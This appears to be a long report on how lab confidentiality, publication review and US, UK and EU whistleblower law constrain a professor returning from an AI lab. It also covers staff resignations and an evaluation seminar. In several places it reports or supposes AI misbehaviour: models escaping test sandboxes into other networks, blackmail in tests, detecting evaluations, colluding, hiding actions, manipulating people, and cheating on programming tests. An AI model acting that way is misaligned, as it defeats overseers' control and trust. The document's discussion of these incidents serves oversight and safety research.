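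Some staff have described an informal rule against publishing a problem without a solution. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 LessWrong essay, reports that a former policy researcher at OpenAI said such papers were "much harder" to publish. An unnamed source told Jasmine Sun of the New York Times much the same in 2026, according to Saunders in *AI Politics 13*. The two sources could be the same person, but the rule also fits OpenAI's public statements. Chris Lehane, a senior executive who handles the company's political strategy, told Sun that it wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics".

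Sun's sources said that Lehane had killed or sidelined research on five subjects: AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the urban-rural gap, ChatGPT's influence on users' career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. Saunders, who is very critical of OpenAI, concedes that there are reasonable objections to the forecasts because the technology is so new. None of these studies tested a model's safety, but they show how a company can prevent a paper by ending the research before there is a draft to reject, which a count of rejected papers would miss.

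The rule makes sense for an unrepaired security hole, which attackers could use as soon as they read about it, but it makes little sense for a survey of who uses ChatGPT. It would be especially hard on the professor's field, because dangerous-capability evaluations are designed to find problems and often find ones that nobody yet knows how to fix.

The policy papers that former academics sent to Brad Carson may be further examples of blocked work. In an interview with Tiku in July 2026, Carson compared the technology companies that had forbidden publication to Exxon, which he said would not let its staff write whatever they wanted about climate change. He called the result "a loss to the broader society". He did not name the companies, so they may not be frontier labs. It is also unclear why they refused. Some of the papers may have contained confidential data or been bad.

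Carson's account also shows that a rejected paper can still reach an influential reader. The authors took a risk by sending him their papers, because most confidentiality agreements make no exception for private copies. Carson could learn from the papers, but other researchers could not check or cite them.

### Technical safety papers at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI may publish more of its technical safety research on existential risk, meaning the risk that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, than on more immediate dangers such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher there, replied that OpenAI published most of its work relevant to existential risk, and that the unpublished work was usually about more immediate dangers. Both may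 be right, since French-Owen had noticed that most of OpenAI's safety staff worked on those dangers. The professor's evaluations would fall in the less-published group.

Researchers have had different experiences with publishing even on existential risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he had met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to the risk. Gao had not, but thought the company had probably blocked some colleagues, and admitted to being unusually willing to ignore such pressure. A former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems until the company disbanded it in 2024, recalled being mostly free to publish, according to *On closed-door AI safety research*.

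Anthropic's staff describe a more permissive system. One prominent employee said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if doing so hurt the company commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another said in 2025 that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" but had to consider how much work a paper would take. Anthropic weighs each publication's benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI development, and has a formal review for difficult cases.

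Anthropic has also published unflattering results. Saunders mentions a study of people who regretted letting Claude make personal decisions for them, and an experiment in which junior engineers using Claude Code worked little faster than others and understood their work less well. But he points out that a reputation for candour is part of Anthropic's brand, and that the public learned about one internal survey of its employees only through a leak. The accounts of its policy come from people who worked there, and outsiders cannot see which papers it held back.

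In a pilot in spring 2026, three outside research groups studied about 250,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) says the company could review their papers only to protect users' privacy, check accuracy, and look for confidential information or information that would help people break its usage rules. The groups could publish findings that were inconvenient for the company. Anthropic's employees are not known to have the same written guarantee, though the outside researchers' guarantee also depends on how broadly Anthropic defines confidential information. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish.

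Only Anthropic is known to have had a policy of favouring safety papers, and the evidence for this comes from its own staff. Nothing suggests that DeepMind exempts safety papers from its tighter rules. At OpenAI, much seems to depend on the subject and the researcher's persistence.

### Preventing misuse and protecting a reputation

Safety findings may go unpublished without anyone having blocked a paper. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists many possible reasons for withholding them, and its author thinks ordinary ones probably explain most cases. Writing a good paper takes a lot of time, and a team under pressure may prefer to use its results inside the company. Engineers may also think a small improvement to a known method is not worth writing up. The author is confident that labs keep some safety research internal but much less sure why, so these reasons are hypotheses.

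The strongest reason to withhold a finding is that someone could use it to do harm. An obvious example is a paper explaining how to get past the safeguards of a powerful model already on sale. The essay also mentions research that would make models more capable as well as safer, and early results that might cause a false alarm. A more unusual worry is that future models will train on papers about AI misbehaving and learn to misbehave in the same way. This seems a weak reason for secrecy, because Alex Turner, the researcher who named the effect, does not want people to stop sharing pessimistic views about AI, and labs can try to filter such papers out of their training data.

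Other reasons are commercial. A lab might want to be the only one that can promise business customers a safe model, or to have a head start if governments tighten the rules. A way to stop models from cheating on programming tests would also make its product more useful, and competitors would want to know the method. The essay cites a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues in which people in the self-driving car industry described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and the same may well be true of AI.

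A lab may also withhold a finding because it would make the lab look bad. Publishing an unsolved problem draws attention to it, and if researchers publish a safeguard that is too expensive to use, people may ask why the lab does not use it. Anthropic, for example, attracted hostile headlines in 2025 after it reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests. A lab that had kept quiet about a similar result would have avoided such headlines.

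These motives can be hard to tell apart, because a company that wants to avoid embarrassment can say it is worried about misuse. One way to distinguish them is to ask what change to the paper would satisfy the reviewer. Suppose the professor writes that a safeguard fails in 30% of very long conversations. If the reviewer is worried about misuse, she can usually remove the exact wording that defeats the safeguard, or wait until engineers have fixed it. If the worry is competition, she can leave out how the lab trained the safeguard, or accept a delay. But if the reviewer wants her to replace the 30% figure with "performance varies", the reviewer is probably trying to protect the lab's reputation.

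Even this test is imperfect, because attackers would learn something just from reading that long conversations work against the safeguard. But customers who rely on the safeguard need to know this too, and attackers have more reason than most customers to find it out for themselves.

### The paper she began at the lab

Suppose the professor wants to finish a paper that reports tests of three of the lab's models, one of them unreleased. Her co-authors are two lab colleagues and one of her doctoral students. She leaves the lab before it has approved the paper.

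Under American copyright law, an employer owns what its employees write as part of their jobs, so the draft almost certainly belongs to the lab. Universities usually let professors own their articles, but that custom does not bind a company. An agreement like xAI's could cover paragraphs she wrote at home. Copyright protects only her wording, so she could describe the same idea in new sentences unless her NDA covers the idea.

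| Part of the project | Who probably controls it | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft text | The lab | Publish it with permission, or write a new paper |
| Results from the unreleased model | The lab | Leave them out unless the lab publishes or clears them |
| Test code written at the lab | The lab | Use it only if the lab has released it under a suitable licence |
| A scoring method her student published before her leave | The student or the university, but anyone may use the published idea | Keep using it |
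| The question of whether safeguards weaken in long conversations | Nobody, if published papers already raise it | Study it with public models |

If the student was an intern at the lab, he probably signed the same kind of agreement as the professor, and the lab owns his work there. If he stayed at the university and only improved his scoring method, he can publish that work separately, provided it contains nothing confidential. But the professor should not have shown him the lab's results without permission, and if she did, removing his name from the paper would not undo the disclosure.

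Co-ownership is little help to a professor who has left a lab and wants to publish a paper she wrote with colleagues there. American law generally lets each co-owner of a jointly written work publish it without the others' consent, but the lab would probably own her share as well as her colleagues', and owning part of the text would not release anyone from an NDA. Journals and conferences also expect every author to approve a submission. Her colleagues still work at the lab and cannot approve the submission until the lab clears the paper, and if she left them off, she would be taking credit for their work.

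A lab's refusal to approve a paper by a professor and her student would hurt the student most. The professor has tenure and many publications, but the student may need the paper to get his first job. Universities often let a company delay publication for a short time, but that does not help if the lab never answers. Professors should therefore avoid making a student's main project depend on a lab's approval.

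A professor may be able to redo her lab research from public sources. She could test publicly available models with new code and new conversations, and other researchers could check her results. The lab might still object that her work was not independent and used confidential information, because she knew in advance which experiment would work.

Her case is much stronger if the question was already in the published literature. She can keep dated notes of the papers that led her to each experiment, and test a range of safeguards and conversation lengths instead of going straight to the one combination she saw fail. If the idea came only from the lab's secret results, she should ask for permission or not pursue it.

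Repeating the work can also make it hard for her to be honest. Suppose the public models all show the failure, but she knows from the lab's data that it disappears in larger ones. She could not cite that data, and a paper implying that all models have the failure would mislead its readers. She should limit her conclusion to the models she tested. If even that would leave a false impression, she should not publish.

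Company review is much easier to settle before a professor leaves the lab, while she can still talk to the reviewers and her colleagues have time for the project. She should ask for written approval of a particular draft, with a list of the data and code she may take. The approval should also cover revisions, because referees often ask for further experiments. If the paper uses an unreleased model, she won't be able to run those experiments on it after her last day.

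## Warnings and public criticism: what the law protects and what gets said

The professor's fifth plan is to tell someone outside the lab about an undisclosed incident. Suppose that in her second year a model under test got out of its sandbox, the isolated system meant to contain it, and spent two days inside another company's network. Nobody was hurt. The lab fixed the flaw and told no one, not even the other company. Her NDA covers the incident, and the way the model got out may be a trade secret. Whistleblower law can override the NDA and trade secret protection, but only if she tells the right person and the incident meets the law's test of wrongdoing or danger.

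### Choosing whom to tell

A professor's own lawyer is the safest person to tell first. Their conversations are privileged, and federal law lets her reveal trade secrets to an attorney in order to report a suspected violation of the law. She should hire the lawyer herself, because the university's lawyers work for the university, which may want to stay on good terms with the lab.

Reports to regulators get the most protection, though some laws cover only reports to certain authorities. Disclosure to a court is also fairly safe if the professor files any secrets under seal, which keeps them out of the public record. Disclosure to legislators is less certain to be protected. A private briefing for a senator might count as a confidential report to a government official, but testimony at a televised hearing would not. A subpoena would put the professor in a much better position, because NDAs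 commonly allow disclosures that the law compels.

American law gives little protection to people at private companies who go to the press. In Tides v. Boeing (2011), the Ninth Circuit ruled against two auditors who had lost their jobs after telling a Seattle newspaper about problems with Boeing's financial controls. The court held that the corporate-fraud law they relied on protects reports to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors, but not to journalists. Disclosures in a lecture are no better protected than disclosures in an interview. In Britain and the European Union, people can sometimes go public lawfully, though usually only after trying to report the problem another way.

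### Reporting a suspected violation of law

Federal trade-secret law gives whistleblowers immunity. Under the statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*, nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for telling a secret "in confidence" to a government official or an attorney if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity applies to any "individual", so it covers former employees and even a student who learned the secret from one.

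According to the official text on govinfo, someone who sues an employer for retaliation may also use the secret in the case if every document containing it stays under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in any employee contract that covers confidential information. If the professor's lab left it out, the lab cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from her under the federal statute.

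The immunity mentions only trade-secret law, so a lab could still argue that the professor broke her contract. Courts often refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who reports lawbreaking to the authorities, but they consider how much the person took. In Cafasso v. General Dynamics (2011), the Ninth Circuit upheld a contract claim against a whistleblower who had copied a vast number of files, most of them irrelevant to her allegations. The professor, by contrast, would be reporting one incident from memory.

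A bigger problem is that the immunity requires a suspected violation of law, and many dangerous things an AI lab might do are legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) imagines an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model could break out of its test environment and reach Hugging Face's systems, as one later did. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected the employee for warning the government.

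Securities law offers another route if the lab misled its investors. A rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to "impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible violation, including by threatening them with a confidentiality agreement. It covers former staff, and the SEC has enforced it against both private and listed companies. The rule would help the professor if the lab had assured investors that no model had ever escaped a test.

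In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's staff agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the SEC pays for tips. They also objected that the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. The SEC is not known to have taken public action. The complaint may still have had some effect, since OpenAI's current policy on raising concerns lets staff go to outside authorities without telling the company.

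### Reporting a danger that may be legal

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, forbids developers to make or enforce contracts that stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to fix the problem. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. However, SB 53 also protects employees who report that a developer has violated the act, and they do not have to show a danger on that scale.

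The protection applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed who was eligible, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The professor qualified while she led evaluations, but an engineer who came across the same incident by chance might not. The act does not mention former employees. She could argue that the lab cannot enforce an NDA she signed as a covered employee, but no court appears to have decided this, so it would be safer for her to report before her last day if she can.

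The act also requires a catastrophic risk to involve a frontier model, which it defines as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A very capable model can take fewer, so a powerful model that the professor watched escape might not count as a frontier model under SB 53.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, even if nobody had broken a law. It would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a similar standard has covered federal employees for decades, and that courts have not required them to show a looming catastrophe.

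In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, extending them to contractors. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. None of these appears to have become law by early December 2026, when Congress was still debating the defence bill. Grassley's original bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

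Congress could also weaken existing protection. A House draft would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. Senate negotiators were also considering an override, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Whether either would cancel SB 53's whistleblower sections depends on the final wording.

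### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any part of an agreement between a worker and an employer that would prevent a protected disclosure. To qualify, the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of failure, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to anyone's health or safety. A danger can count even if no one has broken the law. Courts have applied the law to people who had already left their jobs.

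A British worker can raise a concern with the employer, a lawyer, a member of Parliament or a regulator on an official list. The list includes the Information Commissioner and the Health and Safety Executive, but apparently no body specifically responsible for frontier AI. The worker may go to the press or the public only under stricter conditions. The disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances and not for personal gain. The worker must normally also have raised the matter with the employer or a regulator already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Some of these conditions do not apply if the failure is exceptionally serious.

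Wilkins reported doubts about whether Google could enforce DeepMind's lifelong non-disparagement clause. Section 43J is a good reason for such doubts, but it overrides the clause only for protected disclosures. British courts also require a disclosure to contain enough factual information to show the failure, so a general statement that Google is reckless would probably not qualify.

The EU's whistleblower directive covers people who learn of a breach of certain EU laws through their work, including former staff, contractors and job applicants. Since 2 August 2026 those laws have included the AI Act. The whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and may report to the employer or directly to the authorities. Going public is lawful if the authorities take no appropriate action within the time allowed, usually three months, or if there is an imminent danger to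 the public. Companies cannot remove these rights by contract.

None of this gives much protection to a professor who worked in San Francisco. A California court would be unlikely to apply the directive to her NDA, and the American immunity covers only disclosures to federal, state and local officials. If she told the EU's AI Office about the escape, she might be revealing a trade secret without any legal protection in the United States.

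| Law | Whom it protects | Former staff | What the report must concern | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trade-secret immunity | Any individual | Yes | Suspected violation of law | Officials and lawyers in confidence, courts under seal |
| SEC rule | Any individual | Yes | Possible securities violation | SEC staff |
| California SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Not mentioned | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, some colleagues |
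| UK Employment Rights Act | Workers | Yes | Lawbreaking, danger to health or safety, and some other failures | Employer, lawyers, listed regulators, MPs; the public under conditions |
| EU directive | People who learn of a breach through work | Yes | Breach of the AI Act or other listed EU law | Employer and authorities; the public under conditions |
| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees, and contractors in the defence-bill version | Depends on the final text | Substantial and specific danger, or a violation of law | Employer and government |

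### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies had "substantial non-public information" about their systems' capabilities and the adequacy of their safeguards (Robson, 2024, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction*). They said that confidentiality agreements kept them from sharing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because most of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles.

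1. Companies should not ban criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity. No American law does this in general. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have moved in this direction by changing their own contracts, and they could change them back.

2. Companies should set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. SB 53 meets part of this demand. It requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel and to keep them informed about what happens to a report, but it requires no independent organisation and does not mention former staff.

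3. Companies should support open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets. British and EU law support this in some circumstances.

4. Companies should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The EU directive comes closest, if the information shows a breach of EU law. Britain's conditions for going public are similar in spirit. The American laws described above give no such right.

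The letter asked for less than its critics sometimes assumed, because the signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one existed. Two and a half years later, American employees can report some dangers to the government more safely than in 2024, but they are hardly any freer to tell the public.

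### A report to the regulator, then a lecture

The professor first consults her own lawyer. They write a three-page report from her memory and send it in confidence to California's attorney general. The report explains what happened, who knew, and which laws she suspects the lab of breaking.

Her lawyer would have to work out how those laws apply. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. An escape in which nobody was hurt might still qualify if the model deceived the lab to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in may also have violated computer-crime law, though such laws usually require intent, and it is unclear whose intent that would be. She can use the trade-secret immunity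 even if she is wrong about all of this, as long as she suspects a violation and discloses the information only for that reason.

The company whose network the model entered most urgently needs to know, because the model may have left something behind. But the professor has no clear protection if she calls the company, since its security staff are not government officials. She can ask the attorney general's office to warn the company, but that will probably cause some delay, and an official who does not understand the report may not pass it on.

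Two months later she wants to describe the escape in a lecture to 60 students. She may not, because the immunity covered only her confidential report, and reporting the incident did not make it public. She also should not mention that she made a report, because a student could guess why.

Official publication would help only a little. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and from 2027 the state will publish an annual summary without names. If the escape appears in the summary, the professor can show it to her class, but she would breach her NDA by saying that the escape happened at the lab where she worked.

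The professor can still teach students about this kind of failure, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar escapes in the summer of 2026. Both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Associated Press, 2026). In September, OpenAI announced six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns* (2026). Students could learn a lot from these cases about how escapes happen, but not how common they are, because she cannot say that she knows of another.

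If she had worked in London, the lecture might be lawful under British law. She had already told a public authority, but a tribunal would consider whether that authority was on the official list and whether it was reasonable to tell this audience. It might accept an article in a national newspaper more readily than a lecture to students, who can do nothing about the danger. She would be wiser to raise the incident with the lab in writing first and wait for an answer.

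### What departing researchers said in autumn 2026

Most public warnings from former lab staff are not protected disclosures, and do not need to be. A warning can contain forecasts of what AI may do, opinions about a company's conduct, or internal facts that only an insider could know. A non-disparagement clause can forbid the opinions, and an NDA covers the internal facts. Three researchers who explained their departures in September 2026 offered mainly forecasts and opinions.

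Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He also wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

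Coxon's account of what colleagues believe is a very general kind of inside information. The reports of his resignation mention no undisclosed incident, test result or document. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon did not call either company's safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure on it. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that it would have to: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said that models now detect when someone is testing them, which he described as a daily fact of working with them. This matters a great deal to anyone who designs evaluations, but labs had already published similar findings.

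Some of the most informative statements came from people who still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Unlike the percentage, which is a forecast, the lack of a plan is a fact about the company. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. A former employee bound by a broad NDA might hesitate to write about the lack of a plan or the concern among senior staff.

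Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind safety researcher who left in July, wrote in September that AI "has the potential to kill us all" and that time might be running out to avoid it, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026). His main example was the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a public incident at a different company. Josh Engels, who left DeepMind's safety team to join METR, warned of "immense harm" within five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026). He pointed to reports that models had colluded, hidden their actions and manipulated people, but accepted that no single incident was especially dangerous, according to Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026).

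Neither man is reported to have accused DeepMind of anything specific. They may have had no complaint about it, and Engels said he had enjoyed his job. But they may also have been keeping their promises, and a reader cannot tell which.

Alex Turner's essay *Why I left Google DeepMind*, published in July, is much more specific. It describes his attempts to stop the company's Pentagon deal, including a lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. It also reports senior management's assurances that Google would not give in, which readers can compare with what Google later did. Turner took more legal risk than Chughtai or Engels, although Google does not appear to have taken action against him.

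### How much a forecast tells the public

Insiders' forecasts are hard to interpret because listeners don't know what the forecasts are based on. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that an estimate of 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty. The public would never accept such odds from a plane or a drug. Hubinger's number may be based on confidential test results, or on arguments that anyone can read.

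Nolan notes that the typical machine-learning researcher who answered a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. Hubinger is considerably more worried, because his estimate is close to the second figure but covers only the next decade. The comparison is rough, partly because models have improved enormously since 2022, and it cannot show how much of the difference comes from inside knowledge.

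Forecasts can still change policy. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse writes that, according to Semafor's sources, Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motivation for a bipartisan AI safety bill under negotiation in the Senate. More than 1,300 people at frontier labs had already signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements since 2023.

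The public has heard that insiders are afraid despite the secrecy rules, but the rules make it harder to learn why. A senator drafting a safety bill needs to know how often models escape, how long labs take to notice and which safeguards failed. The professor could answer some of those questions for one lab, but she is not free to publish the answers. They would probably be more useful to the senator than her estimate of the chance of extinction, which she is free to publish.

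### Silence without a contract

People may also say less than their contracts allow. Labs usually control interviews more tightly than social media posts, and people whose job is to speak to the press have the least freedom. Dex Hunter-Torricke helped Google DeepMind write its public messages after ChatGPT's release, and quit in late 2025 to campaign for restraint in the industry. "I only told half the story," he told TIME about his career in technology companies. A communications executive's job is to present the employer well, so his remark is not evidence that DeepMind forbade its scientists to talk about extinction. Chughtai and Engels each published safety research there or worked on the team responsible for it, and the company's published safety plan discusses severe risks. A company more likely influences emphasis, since it chooses which subjects its speakers bring up.

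Fear of retaliation is another restraint. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said her departure was unrelated to the objection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. Outsiders also cannot rule retaliation out, and coworkers may draw their own conclusions.

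Academics who have never worked at a lab can feel a similar pressure. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that just knowing technology companies are hiring can restrict what people research and recommend. Speaking from his former office at MIT, he said most people on that floor had thought about working for Anthropic one day. In May 2026 he announced that he would never work for a big technology company. A friend who works in Congress had told him that lawmakers prefer to hear from experts with some industry affiliation, which gives ambitious academics another reason to stay on good terms with the labs.

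Casper was giving an impression of one floor, and nobody seems to have measured how much academics censor themselves for this reason. Measuring it would be hard, because a student who drops a critical project in the hope of a job leaves no rejected draft. But such self-censorship is plausible, and it would affect many more people than NDAs do. The returning professor may add to it without meaning to, because her students know that she can recommend them to her old team and may avoid topics they think would annoy it.

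Eminence does not always protect people from such pressure. In an essay for Transformer, an AI-policy publication, Turner complained about leading academics he had hoped would oppose the Pentagon's demands on AI companies. He wrote that Stuart Russell, whose Berkeley lab he had worked in, agreed on stage to seek a statement from an association Russell leads, but that the statement never appeared, and that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton stayed publicly silent. This is only Turner's account, and the three may have thought a statement would achieve nothing. If they did hold back, it was not because a lab's contract required it.

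Star researchers inside the labs sometimes have more freedom to speak than academics. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that companies largely let them criticise policy and rivals on X because they are so scarce. OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had openly criticised. This freedom has limits, however, as OpenAI showed when it dismissed three employees over sensitive information. The professor had some of this influence while the lab was afraid of losing her, but she gave it up when she returned to campus.

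A professor who still holds vested equity in a lab could lose money if her criticism of it were taken seriously, and people may discount her praise because she could profit from it. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he kept equity in OpenAI. Nolan reported that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations that could exceed $1 trillion. Unless the terms of the equity forbid it, no contract stops the professor from selling her shares once there is a market for them, or from telling her audience that she owns them.

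## Teaching and supervising students under a duty of confidence

The professor's sixth plan is to teach a graduate seminar on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. Her lab expects her to keep most of what she learned there confidential, while her university expects its students' work to be open. She can satisfy both in a seminar, because no university requires a teacher to tell a class everything she knows. Supervising a thesis is harder, because she has to advise on particular experiments and the student has to be able to publish and explain the result.

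### What universities require

Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969), last amended in 2016, bars research programmes that require secrecy. A programme counts as secret if a sponsor can delay publication for more than about 90 days, or if the research relies on confidential data so central that a group member without access could not take full part in the intellectually significant work. Stanford does not award degrees for secret theses, and students should not start on a topic with a substantial chance of leading to one.

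When Stanford decides on appointments and promotions, it also ignores work that its Advisory Board cannot scrutinise. This hardly matters to a tenured professor, but an assistant professor who spent two years on unpublished evaluations could count little of that work towards promotion.

UC Davis' *Faculty Responsibility to Students* requires the research of students and postdocs to be "entirely open" and gives them the right to talk freely about their progress and findings. Under the University of Nebraska's policy, published by its medical centre, UNMC, faculty are not to assign thesis topics that confidentiality agreements might affect, though an official can authorise exceptions. The University of Cincinnati's *Restricted Research* lets students join a company's proprietary projects only if they can still publish their dissertations. According to MIT's *Holds and restrictions on thesis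 publication*, students should generally not do thesis research on campus if they may be unable to publish the results.

Most of these policies allow short delays, usually so that a sponsor can apply for a patent or check a paper for its own confidential information. The University System of New Hampshire's *Openness, Access, and Participation in Research and Scholarly Activities* limits delays to 30 days. Stanford normally allows 90 days. Its dean of research can approve more, but faculty may not involve a student in a project if the delay could hold up a thesis. The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* allows more than 90 days only if the delay isn't likely to make any student graduate late. Under the University of Toronto's *Publication Policy* (2007), a delay is normally at most 90 days and never more than six months.

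Theses have separate limits on how long they can be withheld. In 2021, MIT could withhold a thesis for 90 days, and an extension required an application to the vice president for research. In exceptional cases, University of Toronto students can postpone public access for up to two years after they graduate, according to the university's *Restrict Thesis Release Date* form.

A six-month embargo like the one reported at Google DeepMind would just fit within Toronto's rule for sponsored research but would be twice Stanford's normal limit. The professor's NDA has no end date, so no permitted delay would be long enough for a thesis containing her lab's confidential results.

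### Why the rules do not cover her NDA

Openness policies mostly govern research that a university hosts. Cincinnati tells faculty not to do secret research "as part of their university duties", Toronto's rule covers research "undertaken in the University", and MIT's covers thesis research on campus. A professor on leave who tests unreleased models at a company's office is doing none of these kinds of research. Her university did not negotiate her NDA and may never have seen it.

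Universities enforce openness largely through the contracts they negotiate themselves. The University of Toronto's research office handles these contracts and checks them against the publication policy, according to the university's *Publication Policy* page. Stanford University's *Export Controls* (2021), a guide to confidentiality agreements, explains that researchers who accept a company's NDA sign as individuals and cannot sign for Stanford. It offers some help with NDAs for Stanford work but excludes consulting arrangements, and it suggests that anyone with further questions consult their own lawyer. The guidance presumably doesn't cover a full-time job during a leave either.

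Nebraska goes a little further by discouraging faculty from giving up their right to publish. But it can make exceptions in special circumstances, and the passage mainly concerns industry-funded research. If the professor worked there, she could probably have signed her lab's agreement without breaking any university rule.

Stanford's rules apply to a professor again once she returns to campus. She cannot have her class sign the lab's NDA so that she can share its confidential information, because Stanford generally prohibits NDAs for class projects. Companies are not supposed to give these classes information they want to keep private.

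Stanford also warns that sharing certain restricted technology with a foreign student can legally count as an export and carry civil and criminal penalties. Export controls would not cover everything the professor learned at the lab, but they generally exempt published information, which is another good reason to build the course from published work.

Her equity could also restrict her students. UC Davis lets students work for a company under a confidentiality agreement in their own time, but not if their mentor has a significant financial interest in the company. If the professor taught there and kept a valuable stake in the lab, her doctoral students could not take such a job at the lab, where she has her best contacts.

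### The seminar, topic by topic

The professor plans six topics. Much of the reading is system cards, the reports that labs publish with new models to describe the models' abilities, tests and safeguards.

| Topic | What she can teach from public sources | What she can offer as judgement | What she must leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing threats to test | Labs' published safety policies | Which threats deserve a test first | Threats that the lab studied but never announced |
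| Drawing out a model's full ability | Papers on prompting and repeated attempts | How hard to try before believing a low score | The lab's settings and the gains it measured |
| Setting thresholds | Thresholds that labs have announced | Whether a threshold is precise enough to be useful | Internal thresholds, and how close a model came to one |
| Models that recognise tests | Published experiments | How much this weakens a reassuring result | Results from unreleased models |
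| Escapes from test environments | The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed | Which precautions to check first | The escape that she reported to the attorney general |
| Reading a system card | Cards from several labs | Which missing details should worry a reader | Anything she knows was missing from her own lab's card |

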